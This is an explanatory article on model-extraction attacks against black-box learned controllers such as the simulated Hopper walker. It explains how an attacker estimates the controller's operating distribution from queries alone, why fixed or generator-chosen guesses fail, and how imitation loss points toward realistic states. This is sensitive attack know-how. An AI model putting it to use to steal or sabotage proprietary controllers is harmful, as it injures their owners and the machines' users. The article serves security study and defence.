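# How an attacker estimates where a black-box controller operates

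## What is a controller's operating distribution, and why does an attacker need it?

A learned controller is a function that takes measurements from a machine and returns a command, many times a second. Engineers usually build it as a neural network and train it by reinforcement learning, in which a training program tries actions, scores them with a numerical reward, and adjusts the network so high-scoring actions become more likely. *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) mentions cooling systems, engine throttle valves and a Festo robot among the applications. Training takes expertise, an accurate simulator and tests on real hardware, so the finished controller is valuable, and a rival or a saboteur may want a copy.

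An attacker who can send a controller inputs and read its commands might copy it without seeing its weights or training data, but choosing the inputs is difficult. A controller in service receives only a small part of the inputs it could accept, and its commands on other inputs are a poor guide to its behaviour in service. Its *operating distribution* is the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in service. An attacker with no recordings of those inputs has to estimate it.

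### A one-legged example

Hopper is a simulated two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and one foot that researchers have used for years to test control methods. The Farama Foundation's reference page, *Hopper*, lists the controller's inputs: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and three joints, the forward and vertical speeds, and four angular velocities. These 11 numbers are the *state*. The controller outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques at the joints, which are the *action*. In symbols, a = π(s), where π is the controller (called a policy in the literature).

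The *environment* is whatever turns a state and an action into the next state, here a physics simulator that advances 0.008 seconds per step. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one run, which lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. The *return* is the total reward over a trajectory. Hopper earns one point per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. The Hopper controller that Zhuang and colleagues attacked had an average return of 3,593. Staying upright earns at most 1,000 points and the torque penalty removes at most 3, so Hopper must have moved forward at about 2.6 metres per second.

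### Training states, deployed states and the valid range

The *valid input range* gives the lowest and highest value that each input takes in normal use. Hopper's declared limits are minus and plus infinity, but the range in practice is much tighter. The current version of the simulator clips velocities at ±10, and a run ends if the torso sinks below 0.7 metres or tilts more than 0.2 radians either way. To get a range for a defence they were testing, Zhuang and colleagues took the minimum and maximum that each input had reached in training.

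A range of this kind defines a box of states, most of which the controller may never visit. Zhuang and colleagues found strong correlations among Hopper's inputs, so a state can fall within all 11 limits and still be a posture the figure never adopts. The operating distribution describes which parts of the box the deployed controller visits, and how often.

The operating distribution also depends on the controller. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines it as the average of the state distributions at each step when the controller runs for T steps. Each action affects the next state, so two controllers driving the same machine will generally produce different averages.

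The states seen in training are yet another collection, because they include those the controller reached while it still performed poorly. Recorded Hopper data show the size of the effect. Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on expert trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper* gives the mean and spread (standard deviation) of each input under a fully trained controller, and two related pages do the same for a partly trained controller and for "medium-replay" data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes medium-replay data as everything stored during the training of the partly trained controller. The average returns below come from *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023).

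| Recorded states | Average return | Forward speed, m/s: mean (spread) | Torso angle, rad: mean (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained controller | 3,511 | 2.61 (0.59) | −0.112 (0.045) |
| Partly trained controller | 1,422 | 2.11 (0.85) | −0.085 (0.054) |
| Training history of the partly trained controller | 467 | 1.37 (1.05) | −0.044 (0.064) |

The two sets of figures are consistent. The fully trained runs last 973 steps on average, and at 1 + 2.61 points per step that comes to about 3,510 points.

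The bottom two rows describe the same controller. Once trained, it moved at 2.11 metres per second, but during training it averaged 1.37, with a wider spread. Even an attacker who recovered the training states exactly would therefore underestimate the deployed controller's speed and overestimate how much it varies.

Zhuang and colleagues claim that an estimate made with their method stays useful after the owner updates the controller, provided the training distribution does not change. In the top two rows, the mean speed shifts by half a metre per second between the partly and the fully trained controller, about 0.6 times the spread of the partly trained controller's speeds. An estimate made from the partly trained controller would be off for the fully trained one, though probably not useless.

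### Why pixels are easier

An attacker can skip much of this work when the target is an image classifier. Every pixel is a number from 0 to 255, all pixels share one unit, and the attacker can send public photographs. The attacker knows the range of the inputs but may still not know their distribution. *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025), a dissertation that includes the *Stealthy Imitation* work, treats medical image models as a separate hard case because outsiders have no scans to send.

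An attacker has no such starting point for a controller. Zhuang describes a controller's inputs as a mixture of task-specific sensor readings whose meaning and scale the attacker does not know. In the fully trained Hopper data, the torso angle has a spread of 0.045 radians and the foot's angular velocity has a spread of 5.84 radians per second, about 130 times as large. If an attacker drew every input from one bell curve centred on zero and wide enough for the foot's velocity, only about 3% of the draws would put the torso angle within the 0.2-radian limit for a run.

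A controller also differs from a classifier in where its data come from. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) points out that a classifier learns from a fixed dataset, which an outsider can imitate by collecting similar examples. A controller's data come from an environment that reacts to its actions, so an outsider without that environment cannot easily produce similar data.

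### Queries, surrogates and their two uses

*Black-box access* means that the attacker sees a model's outputs but not its weights, gradients or training data. The controller under attack is the *target* (many papers write "victim"). A *query* is a state that the attacker sends to the target to see what action it returns. With enough state-action pairs, the attacker can train a *surrogate*, its own model that behaves like the target. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this a substitute model. The attacker usually trains the surrogate by *behavioural cloning*, which is supervised learning with the target's actions as the correct answers.

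Behavioural cloning minimises the average difference between the surrogate's actions and the target's over the states the attacker chooses to send. The attacker needs the operating distribution to choose those states, because a surrogate that matches the target only on states the machine never reaches is useless as a controller.

Small errors can also grow. Ross and colleagues restate a theorem about a clone that picks the wrong action with probability ε on the states its teacher visits. If each step adds at most one unit of cost, the clone's extra cost over T steps can be as high as T²ε, because one mistake may lead it into states it wasn't trained on. Over Hopper's 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand is enough to allow the maximum total cost. This is an upper limit, and the theorem applies to actions that are either right or wrong, whereas Hopper's torques vary continuously.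 It therefore shows the danger but doesn't predict how a clone would perform.

Two measurements recur in this literature. The *return ratio* is the surrogate's average return in the environment divided by the target's, so a perfect copy scores 100%. The *KL divergence* measures how poorly an estimate Q approximates the true operating distribution P. It is the average of log(P(s)/Q(s)) over states s drawn from P, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Because the average is over states the target visits, it rises sharply when Q gives almost no probability to some of them. An estimate's *coverage* is the extent to which it gives probability to the states the target visits.

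An attacker may want the surrogate as a free copy of the target controller, or as a way to mislead the target. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to the state that a controller receives, chosen to make the controller act badly. A standard method, the fast gradient method, shifts every input by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Finding that direction requires gradients, which black-box access does not provide, so the attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and applies it to the target. If the target also acts badly, the perturbation has *transferred*.

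Perturbations made to attack one controller can also severely disrupt another. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked controllers that had learned manipulation tasks from demonstrations. Transferred perturbations cut the success rate by up to 88% on one task and up to 100% on another. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) had already asked whether an attacker could passively observe a controller and build a copy good enough to use in attacking the original.

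An attacker more clearly needs a good estimate of the operating distribution to copy a controller than to mislead it. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that a model trained on a merely related task can yield perturbations that transfer. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, found that an attacker at a simulated junction did as much damage by reporting the longest permitted queue as by using a surrogate. The attacker could only exaggerate its own queue, so a surrogate could add little.

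The estimate is also valuable in itself because, as Zhuang and colleagues note, it can reveal which sensors a machine carries or how its owner preprocesses their readings.

### What different attackers have

How much an attacker must estimate depends on what else it has. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker no queries but supplies 20 recorded episodes and an environment that matches the task. The attacker in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cannot inspect the controller but can run the environment freely, an assumption the paper calls widely used.

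Other attackers start from the *dynamics*, the rule that determines how the machine moves from one state to the next. In *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the attacker knows the rule is linear but doesn't know its matrix. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the attacker quietly records the commands going into a plant and the measurements coming out, and fits a neural network to them. Saleh and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, sees only its own road into the junction.

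| What the attacker has | Example | What that access leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Zhuang and colleagues: send any state, read the action | What a real state looks like |
| Recorded behaviour | Fan and colleagues: 20 episodes, with a matching environment | The target's answers to states outside the recordings |
| A simulator | *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*: free runs of the environment | Which states this particular controller steers towards |
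| Knowledge of the dynamics | *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*: the form of the equation, without its matrix | How the controller chooses its actions |
| A partial view of the state | Saleh and colleagues: 4 of 16 inputs, plus the signal phase chosen | The other 12 inputs |

An attacker may not need to see all of a controller's inputs. Saleh and colleagues' surrogate predicted the signal correctly 79% of the time from 4 inputs, compared with 99% from all 16, but attacks using the weaker surrogate still did comparable damage.

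### The threat model of query-only estimation

*Stealthy Imitation* concerns the attacker in the top row. Its target is a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning that takes a vector of n numbers and returns k numbers, each between −1 and 1. The target observes its environment fully. The attacker wants a surrogate with a similar return in that environment, and may send a fixed total number of queries, up to 50 million in the experiments. Zhuang and colleagues list what it does not know:

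- the target's architecture and the algorithm that trained it;
- the environment, including the distribution of starting states, the rule for the next state and the reward;
- the meaning of the inputs and of the outputs;
- the range of the inputs and the distribution of the states that the target visits;
- how confident the target is in each possible action.

They leave out controllers that take images as input because the range of an image is typically known in advance. This reason is unrelated to whether such controllers are safe from copying.

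The attacker does know how many numbers the controller takes as input and how many it returns. It also knows the action limits, since one step of the method discards every output that is exactly −1 or 1. It can send states in any order, even a physically impossible one, and always receive the controller's action. In the main experiments, the surrogate also shares the target's basic architecture, which the attacker is not supposed to know. This seems to matter little for the estimate. When Zhuang and colleagues varied the surrogate's size, the estimated distribution developed in much the same way, though the surrogate's return became more erratic.

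The paper describes two situations in which an attacker would know this little. The attacker may have reached someone else's controller over a network without knowing what machine it controls. Or the attacker could interact with the machine but prefers not to, because of the time, the expense, or the risk of detection or damage. Both are plausible, but the paper names no deployed controller that answers strangers' queries about arbitrary states, and all its experiments run in simulation. In either situation, the attacker has to guess the states and then revise the guess according to how hard the target's answers are to imitate.

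## What goes wrong when the attacker guesses the distribution?

An attacker who knows only that a controller takes 11 numbers as input can still guess how those numbers are distributed. A simple guess is a Gaussian, or bell curve, for each input, with a mean that sets its centre and a standard deviation that sets its width. The attacker draws states from these curves, sends them to the controller as queries and trains a surrogate to copy the answers. If the curves are off-centre or too narrow, the surrogate gets few examples of some states that the machine reaches. If they are too wide, most of the queries are for states that the machine never reaches.

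### The cost of a wrong centre or width

Suppose that in service one input follows a Gaussian P with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the attacker guesses a Gaussian Q with mean m and standard deviation w. The KL divergence from the truth to the guess is

KL(P‖Q) = log(w/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2w²) − 1/2

with natural logarithms. The derivation, which *eXact-Prior Variational Autoencoder (X-VAE)* (2026) sets out, starts from the log of the ratio of the two densities at a point x: log(w/σ) − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) + (x − m)²/(2w²). On average over P, (x − μ)² equals σ² and (x − m)² equals σ² + (μ − m)². Substituting these gives the formula.

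The table below applies it to several wrong guesses. The last column gives the share of queries that fall within two true standard deviations of the true mean, where 95% of the real values lie.

| Guess for one input | KL divergence | Queries within two true standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 95% |
| Mean off by 3 standard deviations, correct width | 4.5 | 16% |
| Half the true width | 0.81 | over 99.9% |
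| Twice the true width | 0.32 | 68% |
| One tenth of the true width | 47 | about 100% |
| Ten times the true width | 1.8 | 16% |
| A hundred times the true width | 4.1 | 1.6% |

The guess with one tenth of the true width has by far the highest divergence, although nearly all of its queries are realistic. They fall in the middle of the true range, so the surrogate gets almost no data from the rest. The off-centre guess and the guess that is ten times too wide both put 16% of their queries in the true range, but the off-centre guess has a divergence of 4.5 and the wide guess 1.8. The wide guess spreads its useful queries evenly over the range, while the off-centre guess puts nearly all of them at one edge and leaves the far side almost empty.

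The asymmetry arises because the average runs only over states that the target visits (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). The divergence is therefore large wherever the guess fails to cover those states (*An Introduction to Variational Inference*, 2021). A guess that is too wide also increases the divergence, because it leaves less probability inside the true range, but this increase grows only with the logarithm of the width. If the average ran over the attacker's queries instead, the figures would swap, to 47 for the guess that is ten times too wide and 1.8 for the one that is ten times too narrow.

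For an attacker, wasting some queries seems better than missing a region where the controller operates. Each wasted query uses up only one query, but if the attacker's guess leaves out a region, the surrogate gets no examples from it, however many queries the attacker sends.

The formula also shows why an attacker who is unsure of the centre should widen the guess. For a fixed error in the mean, the divergence is lowest when w² = σ² + (μ − m)². The fully trained Hopper controller moves at 2.61 metres per second with a spread of 0.59, so a guess centred on zero is off by 4.4 standard deviations. The best width for that guess is about 2.7 metres per second, or 4.5 times the true spread.

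### Eleven inputs at once

With several independent inputs, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for each input, as *Diffusion Models* (2025) shows. Zhuang and colleagues seem to report the average per input instead. On simulated robot-arm tasks with 12 to 25 inputs, they shifted the guess by three standard deviations on every input and reported a divergence of 4.5. The sum would be between 54 and about 113.

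With several inputs, the share of useful queries shrinks much faster because the shares for each input multiply. If the attacker samples each of 11 independent Gaussian inputs ten times too widely, the chance that a query falls within two true standard deviations on all 11 is 0.1585 to the eleventh power, or about 1.6 in a billion. Even 50 million queries would most likely include no such query. With a correct guess, about 60% of queries would fall in that range.

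The divergence in this example is only 1.8 per input. Zhuang and colleagues started their own search on Hopper from a worse guess by this measure, with a divergence of 2.68. A guess can therefore have a moderate KL divergence and still yield practically no realistic states, so an attacker with a limited budget has reason to consider both the divergence and the share of queries that are realistic.

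Real wide guesses do better than the example suggests, partly because a controller's inputs differ in scale, so no single width is ten times too large for all of them. The next table gives the divergence of three zero-centred guesses for three Hopper inputs, taken from the recordings of the fully trained controller. It assumes that the foot's angular velocity averages zero.

| Hopper input | True mean (spread) | Guessed width 1 | Guessed width 10 | Guessed width 100 |
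|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso angle, rad | −0.112 (0.045) | 2.6 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Forward speed, m/s | 2.61 (0.59) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Foot's angular velocity, rad/s | 0, assumed (5.84) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Sum of the three | | 21.0 | 7.5 | 14.2 |

A width of 1 is far too large for the torso angle and far too small for the foot's velocity. A width of 10 is almost exactly right for the foot's velocity but wastes queries on the torso angle. A width of 10 is the best compromise on these three inputs, though the other eight could change the ranking.

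The other reason is that surrogates generalise. A neural network trained on states scattered around the true range may still give roughly correct answers inside it if the target's behaviour is simple enough. Image classifiers provide some evidence for this. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) copied a classifier of photographed house-number digits by sending it random inputs, and the copy classified over 84% of real test images correctly.

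On a harder task, the choice of queries mattered much more. The target, which sorted small photographs into ten classes, was 95.5% accurate. A copy reached 93.5% when the attacker sent images from a closely related collection, but at most 66.6% with house numbers and at most 37.2% with handwritten digits. Truong and colleagues conclude that queries need to resemble the training data mainly when the task is complex. It is hard to say in advance how complex a walking controller's task is compared with these.

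### Fixed guesses on Hopper

Zhuang and colleagues tested the three guesses from the table as baselines for their own attack. They drew every input from a Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, recorded the target's actions, and trained a surrogate by behavioural cloning on all the queries.

With 5 million queries on Hopper, the guess with a standard deviation of 10 did best of the three, producing a surrogate with a return ratio of 70%. At larger budgets, its return ratio soon fell below 25%. The guess with a standard deviation of 1 gave promising results at 35 million queries, but not consistently across budgets. The proposed method, which updates its guess, reached 97% with 5 million queries.

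More queries from the same distribution should make the surrogate fit the target more closely on that distribution, but this need not improve it on Hopper's real states, which almost none of the extra queries resemble. Chance may also partly explain why the surrogate got worse with more queries. Each return ratio is an average over eight runs of a surrogate, and Zhuang and colleagues describe repeated training with different random seeds for their own method but not for the fixed guesses. The 70% and the fall below 25% are therefore better evidence that fixed guesses are unreliable than of how good each one is.

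An attacker who tries several widths for the guessed distribution also ends up with several surrogates. Without access to the environment, the attacker can't run them to find out which one works.

### Letting a generator choose the queries

*Data-free model extraction* replaces the fixed guess with a neural network, the generator, that produces the queries. In Truong and colleagues' version, the generator turns random noise into an image. The target and the surrogate both classify the image, and the attacker measures how far apart their answers are. Training then alternates between two steps:

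- adjust the surrogate to make the difference smaller;
- adjust the generator to produce images that make the difference larger.

So the surrogate keeps receiving examples it still gets wrong. Adjusting the generator requires the gradient of the difference with respect to the image, and part of that gradient runs through the target, which is a black box. Truong and colleagues estimate it by moving the image a tiny step in a random direction and querying the target again. The estimate is crude, but it points in the right direction often enough to be useful. In their standard setting, 71% of the queries are used to train the surrogate and the rest to train the generator.

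The method worked well on images. Its surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy on the ten-class photographs after 20 million queries, and 95.2% on the house numbers after 2 million, where the target's accuracy was 96.2%. *MAZE* (2020) also trains its generator to produce images on which the surrogate and target disagree. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) instead trains two surrogates and steers the generator towards images on which they disagree with each other. At least one surrogate must differ from the target on such an image, and the attacker no longer has to estimate a gradient through the target.

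Truong and colleagues' generator ends in a hyperbolic tangent function, which confines every output to the range from −1 to 1. This is harmless for images, but for a controller it amounts to guessing the valid input range. A generator with this limit cannot produce Hopper's typical forward speed of 2.6 metres per second.

Zhuang and colleagues therefore adapted the method. They replaced the image-processing layers with ordinary ones, and either removed the final function or replaced it with a layer that could learn its own scale and offset. They also multiplied the generator's output by 1, 10 or 100. They ran each of the six resulting versions with five random seeds, and every version produced surrogates with low return ratios.

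The proposed explanation is that any region the generator starts in contains a practically unlimited supply of states on which the surrogate and the target differ. The generator can keep raising the difference by adjusting individual states, so nothing pushes it toward a region with a different centre or scale. This does little harm with images, because their known range keeps the search near the right place.

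This explanation is plausible and fits the method's design. Truong and colleagues say that generators of this type usually learn to reproduce a fixed data distribution, whereas theirs seeks inputs on which the surrogate and the target currently disagree, and these change during training. That objective does not favour states that a machine would visit. Still, Zhuang and colleagues did not measure where the generator's queries ended up, so their explanation is untested. They also made the adaptations themselves, as a comparison for their own attack, and someone set on making the generator work might have got better results.

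### Which errors matter most

An attacker with a rough estimate of the distribution would want to know whether to improve the means or the standard deviations first. Zhuang and colleagues tested this by starting from the true mean and standard deviation of every input and distorting one of the two. In one series, they kept the means and multiplied all the standard deviations by a common factor. In the other, they kept the standard deviations and moved each input's mean by a chosen number of standard deviations in a random direction. They drew 1 million queries from each distorted distribution and trained a surrogate on them until it stopped improving.

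Small errors in width did less harm than errors in the mean, which is consistent with the formula. A width that is 20% too large adds 0.03 to the divergence of an input and one that is 20% too small adds 0.06, while a mean that is off by one standard deviation adds 0.5. But larger errors in width can matter more. Halving the width adds as much divergence as moving the mean by 1.3 standard deviations.

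The comparison is somewhat loose, because multiplying the width and shifting the mean have no common unit. The shifts also add up across inputs. If all 11 of Hopper's means are off by one standard deviation, the centre of the guess is √11, or about 3.3, standard deviations from the true centre. Hardly any real states are that far out in that direction, so a shift that looks modest on each input is large overall.

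### Why a low cloning error proves little

The attacker can check how well the surrogate matches the target's actions on fresh queries from the guess Q, but needs it to match them on the operating distribution P. If C is the largest value of P(s)/Q(s) over all states s, then the average error under P is at most C times the average error under Q. When Q gives no probability to a region that the target visits, C is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error. The surrogate's actions in that region could be completely wrong even if it did well on the attacker's queries.

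A Gaussian guess never gives exactly zero probability, but P/Q can still be very large or unbounded. If the guess is too narrow, or has the right width but the wrong centre, P/Q grows without limit in the tails. If it is correctly centred but ten times too wide on each of 11 independent inputs, C is finite but equals 10¹¹. To guarantee an average error of 0.01 on the operating distribution, the attacker would then need an error of 10⁻¹³ on its queries. These guarantees cover the worst case, and the error will usually be smaller if the target is smooth, but the attacker has to rely entirely on that smoothness.

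*Covariate shift* is a mismatch between the inputs a model is trained on and those it receives in use. It affects a copied controller in two ways. The attacker's queries differ from the states the target visits, and once the surrogate is running, its own mistakes take it to states the target would not have visited.

The result that Ross and colleagues restate concerns the surrogate's own mistakes, which at an error rate of ε can cause a loss of up to T²ε over T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple argument for the square. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and if the surrogate never recovers, it loses all the remaining steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand over 1,000 steps, the expected loss is then about 368 steps, compared with one step if the surrogate recovered immediately from every mistake.

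In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) prove a similar result for tasks without a fixed end, where rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. The loss can grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and they construct a task in which it does. Both results measure the clone's error on the states its teacher visits. An attacker working from a guess doesn't have those states, so it can't calculate the ε in the theorems.

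Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the reward a clone loses need not grow with the length of the task if the clone trains with a logarithmic loss, the set of possible clones includes the teacher, and the total reward stays within a fixed range. Their experiments on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot similar to Hopper, supported this result. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such guarantees require a precision that no clone can reach when a deterministic teacher's actions vary continuously. They construct tasks in which the error of any smooth, deterministic clone grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the machine damps out disturbances.

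Hopper's controller and its surrogate are smooth, deterministic and continuous, so the pessimistic result is more relevant. But that result describes a worst case, which a surrogate that earns 97% of the target's return has clearly avoided. The benchmarks may be too easy to expose the problem. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) found that plain cloning solved the benchmarks then in common use, provided it could learn from the expert's own states, and argued that these tasks fail to show the compounding errors that occur on real machines. Even so, Zhuang and colleagues blame compounding errors for the erratic returns of their surrogates of different sizes.

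DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy for compounding errors, runs the clone, records the states it reaches, queries the teacher for its action in each, and retrains the clone on the answers. An attacker with query access can ask the target about any state, but without the environment it cannot run the first two steps, so it does not know which states its surrogate would reach.

A guess that is slightly too wide may compensate for some of this. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth in error when the teacher's recorded behaviour is sufficiently spread out. By analogy, a surrogate trained on queries from just outside the operating distribution would learn how the target recovers from small errors. But the theorem covers recorded runs, not states that an attacker makes up, and Zhuang and colleagues' test of the width was not designed to detect such a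 benefit.

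## Why do a controller's answers reveal where it was trained?

An attacker with no recordings and no simulator can judge a guess only by the target's answers. Zhuang and colleagues assume that a controller behaves in complicated ways on the kinds of states it was trained on and more simply elsewhere, because training did little to shape its behaviour there. If so, the target should be harder for a surrogate to imitate on states like those in training than on other states.

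Hopper illustrates why a controller's answers might reveal where it was trained. Near its usual posture, a good controller has to change its torques as the torso tips and the foot lands. At a torso angle of 2 radians, ten times the limit for a run, the controller never had to learn what to do, and it may return nearly the same torques across many such states. If so, a surrogate can learn those torques from a few examples.

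A high imitation error is therefore a sign of a good guess. The attacker still wants the final surrogate to have a low error, but when comparing guesses, it should prefer the one on which a surrogate has the highest error, given the same number of queries and amount of training. The attack's update rule uses this preference to set a new mean and width for each input.

### A test on 600 guesses

Zhuang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each, they started with the true mean and standard deviation of every input and made 600 wrong guesses by randomly shifting each mean up or down by a random amount between 0 and 4 standard deviations. They kept the standard deviations at their true values.

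For each guess, they sent the target 100,000 queries and trained a surrogate for one epoch, a single pass through the training data. They then measured the validation loss, which is the surrogate's error on queries held back from training. The loss for one action is half the squared difference between the surrogate's action and the target's if they differ by less than 1, and the absolute difference minus a half otherwise.

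Finally, they ranked the guesses by validation loss and by KL divergence and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. A value of −1 would mean that guesses with higher loss always had lower divergence, and 0 would mean no consistent relation.

| Target | Inputs | Rank correlation | Chance that the harder of two guesses is the closer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | −0.84 | 82% |
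| Walker2D | 17 | −0.78 | 79% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.81 | 81% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the two quantities are jointly normal. On that assumption, an attacker who compares two random guesses and keeps the harder one chooses correctly about four times in five. Correlations this strong would be extremely unlikely by chance (p < 10⁻¹²¹).

The surrogates trained very little: each made one pass through at most 100,000 examples in batches of 1,024, or at most 98 weight updates. With enough data and training, a surrogate with the same basic architecture could in principle have matched the target anywhere. The loss therefore measures how quickly a surrogate learns the target's behaviour, and a much longer training run might weaken the signal.

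The biggest gap in the test is that every guess had the correct standard deviation on every input, which a real attacker does not know. The correlations therefore don't show that the loss can identify a guess that is too wide or too narrow.

It is also unclear how many guesses were close to the truth. A shift of z standard deviations adds z²/2 to an input's divergence, so the ends of the reported range, about 0 and 8, match shifts of 0 and 4 on every input. But if each of Hopper's 11 shifts was a separate random draw, as the description suggests, large and small shifts would mostly average out. Nearly all the guesses would then have a divergence between about 1 and 5 per input, and most likely none would be as low as 0.51, which the full attack reached on Hopper. The test would therefore give little evidence about whether the loss keeps rising as a good guess gets better. If one size of shift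 applied to all inputs instead, about a quarter of the guesses would have a divergence of 0.51 or lower.

At the other extreme, the attack's starting guess on HalfCheetah had a divergence of 19.6, well beyond the tested range. The test also concerns the average loss of a whole guess, so it supports using that loss to choose between guesses but is only indirect evidence for the scores the attack gives to individual states.

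One algorithm, soft actor-critic, trained all three targets. Zhuang's 2025 dissertation repeats the test without adding targets. Its chapter on medical models describes a loosely similar pattern in very different models, which also behaved more simply outside their field. These models write radiology reports, and they gave simplistic, repetitive answers to non-medical images.

### Why a network might be simpler away from its data

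The three targets are ReLU networks. A ReLU unit leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of these units divides the space of states into regions and applies a single linear formula, Ws + b, in each.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained these networks on nonlinear functions. They then followed the predictions outwards from the origin, beyond the training range, and fitted straight lines to them. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation, and the predictions often became nearly linear close to the training data.

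They also proved a version of this result. If an input moves from a point x = tv, at distance t along a direction v, by a further step hv, the change in the network's output approaches βh as t grows. The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks with two layers, but they found the same behaviour in experiments with networks of various depths and widths.

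Linear behaviour is easy to copy. Xu and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, a network can learn an exactly linear function of d inputs from 2d well-chosen examples. Hopper has 11 inputs, so it would need 22 examples.

However, the slope can differ between directions. A guess shifted far to one side covers a narrow range of directions, where a single linear formula may describe the target well. A very wide guess centred on zero covers all directions, so the target can still look complicated however far out the queries go. This is another reason to doubt that results for guesses with a shifted mean also apply to guesses with the wrong width.

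The targets then pass their outputs through the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which has an upper limit of 1 and reaches 0.995 at an input of 3. If the linear part keeps growing with distance, the action soon becomes nearly constant at one of its limits, and a constant is even easier to copy than a sloping line. The targets' design implies this, but Zhuang and colleagues do not report how often it happened.

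An action at its limit doesn't prove that a state is unfamiliar. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) found that trained controllers often chose extreme actions in normal operation, particularly on tasks with a walker, a four-legged robot or a finger that spins an object. Controllers limited to the two extremes did about as well on most tasks. The theory they draw on predicts switching between extremes when actions carry no penalty, but generally not when the penalty grows with the square of the action. Hopper's penalty does grow this way, though it is very small.

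Frequent extreme actions do not necessarily destroy the signal, because a surrogate still has to learn when the target switches. But they weaken the case for discarding answers of exactly −1 or 1, which Zhuang and colleagues justify partly by expecting most control systems to avoid extreme actions. In single-precision arithmetic, tanh returns exactly 1 only for inputs above about 9, so this filter would keep an action of 0.99 but remove some real states if the controller switches very sharply.

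Some networks instead revert to a constant on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found this on eight image and text datasets. The predictions moved towards the best answer a network could give without seeing its input, which for squared error is the average training label. The paper attributes this to unfamiliar inputs fitting the network's learned weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed offsets determine the output.

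This mechanism probably matters less for Hopper. Kang and colleagues studied inputs with far more components than Hopper's 11, and they left imitation learning and policy-gradient methods to future work. They also found exceptions. As they added speckled noise to photographs, one model's age estimates moved away from the constant, possibly because the model treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

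More recent work helps explain when each pattern occurs. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that networks with few inputs and no normalisation extend their last linear piece, while normalised networks and those with many inputs tend towards a constant. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard size. A single layer normalisation step kept outputs bounded and made them level off quickly outside the training range, whereas plain ReLU networks continued the local trend. The guarantee of bounded outputs applies to infinitely wide networks, but small trained networks behaved the same way.

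Networks with hidden tanh or sigmoid units also level off. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) states that they converge exponentially to a constant as they approach the border of their training data. But in an experiment by Rocha and colleagues, the output of a sigmoid network trained on x² between −3 and 3, where the function reaches 9, kept rising beyond that range and levelled off only near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

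A straight line and a constant are both easy to copy, so it matters little to the attacker which pattern applies. The theory therefore supports half of the hypothesis fairly well: a typical network should be simple far from its training data, at least in any one direction.

The other half, that a controller is especially complicated where it operates, has weaker support. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) counted how many linear regions a controller's path crosses per unit of distance, which measures how finely the network divides the states. They trained ReLU controllers with 18 network layouts on four tasks, including HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker. The density of regions along the finished controller's paths rose by only about 50% during training, and paths produced by random actions had densities in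 the same range. Another experiment, with soft actor-critic, gave a similar result.

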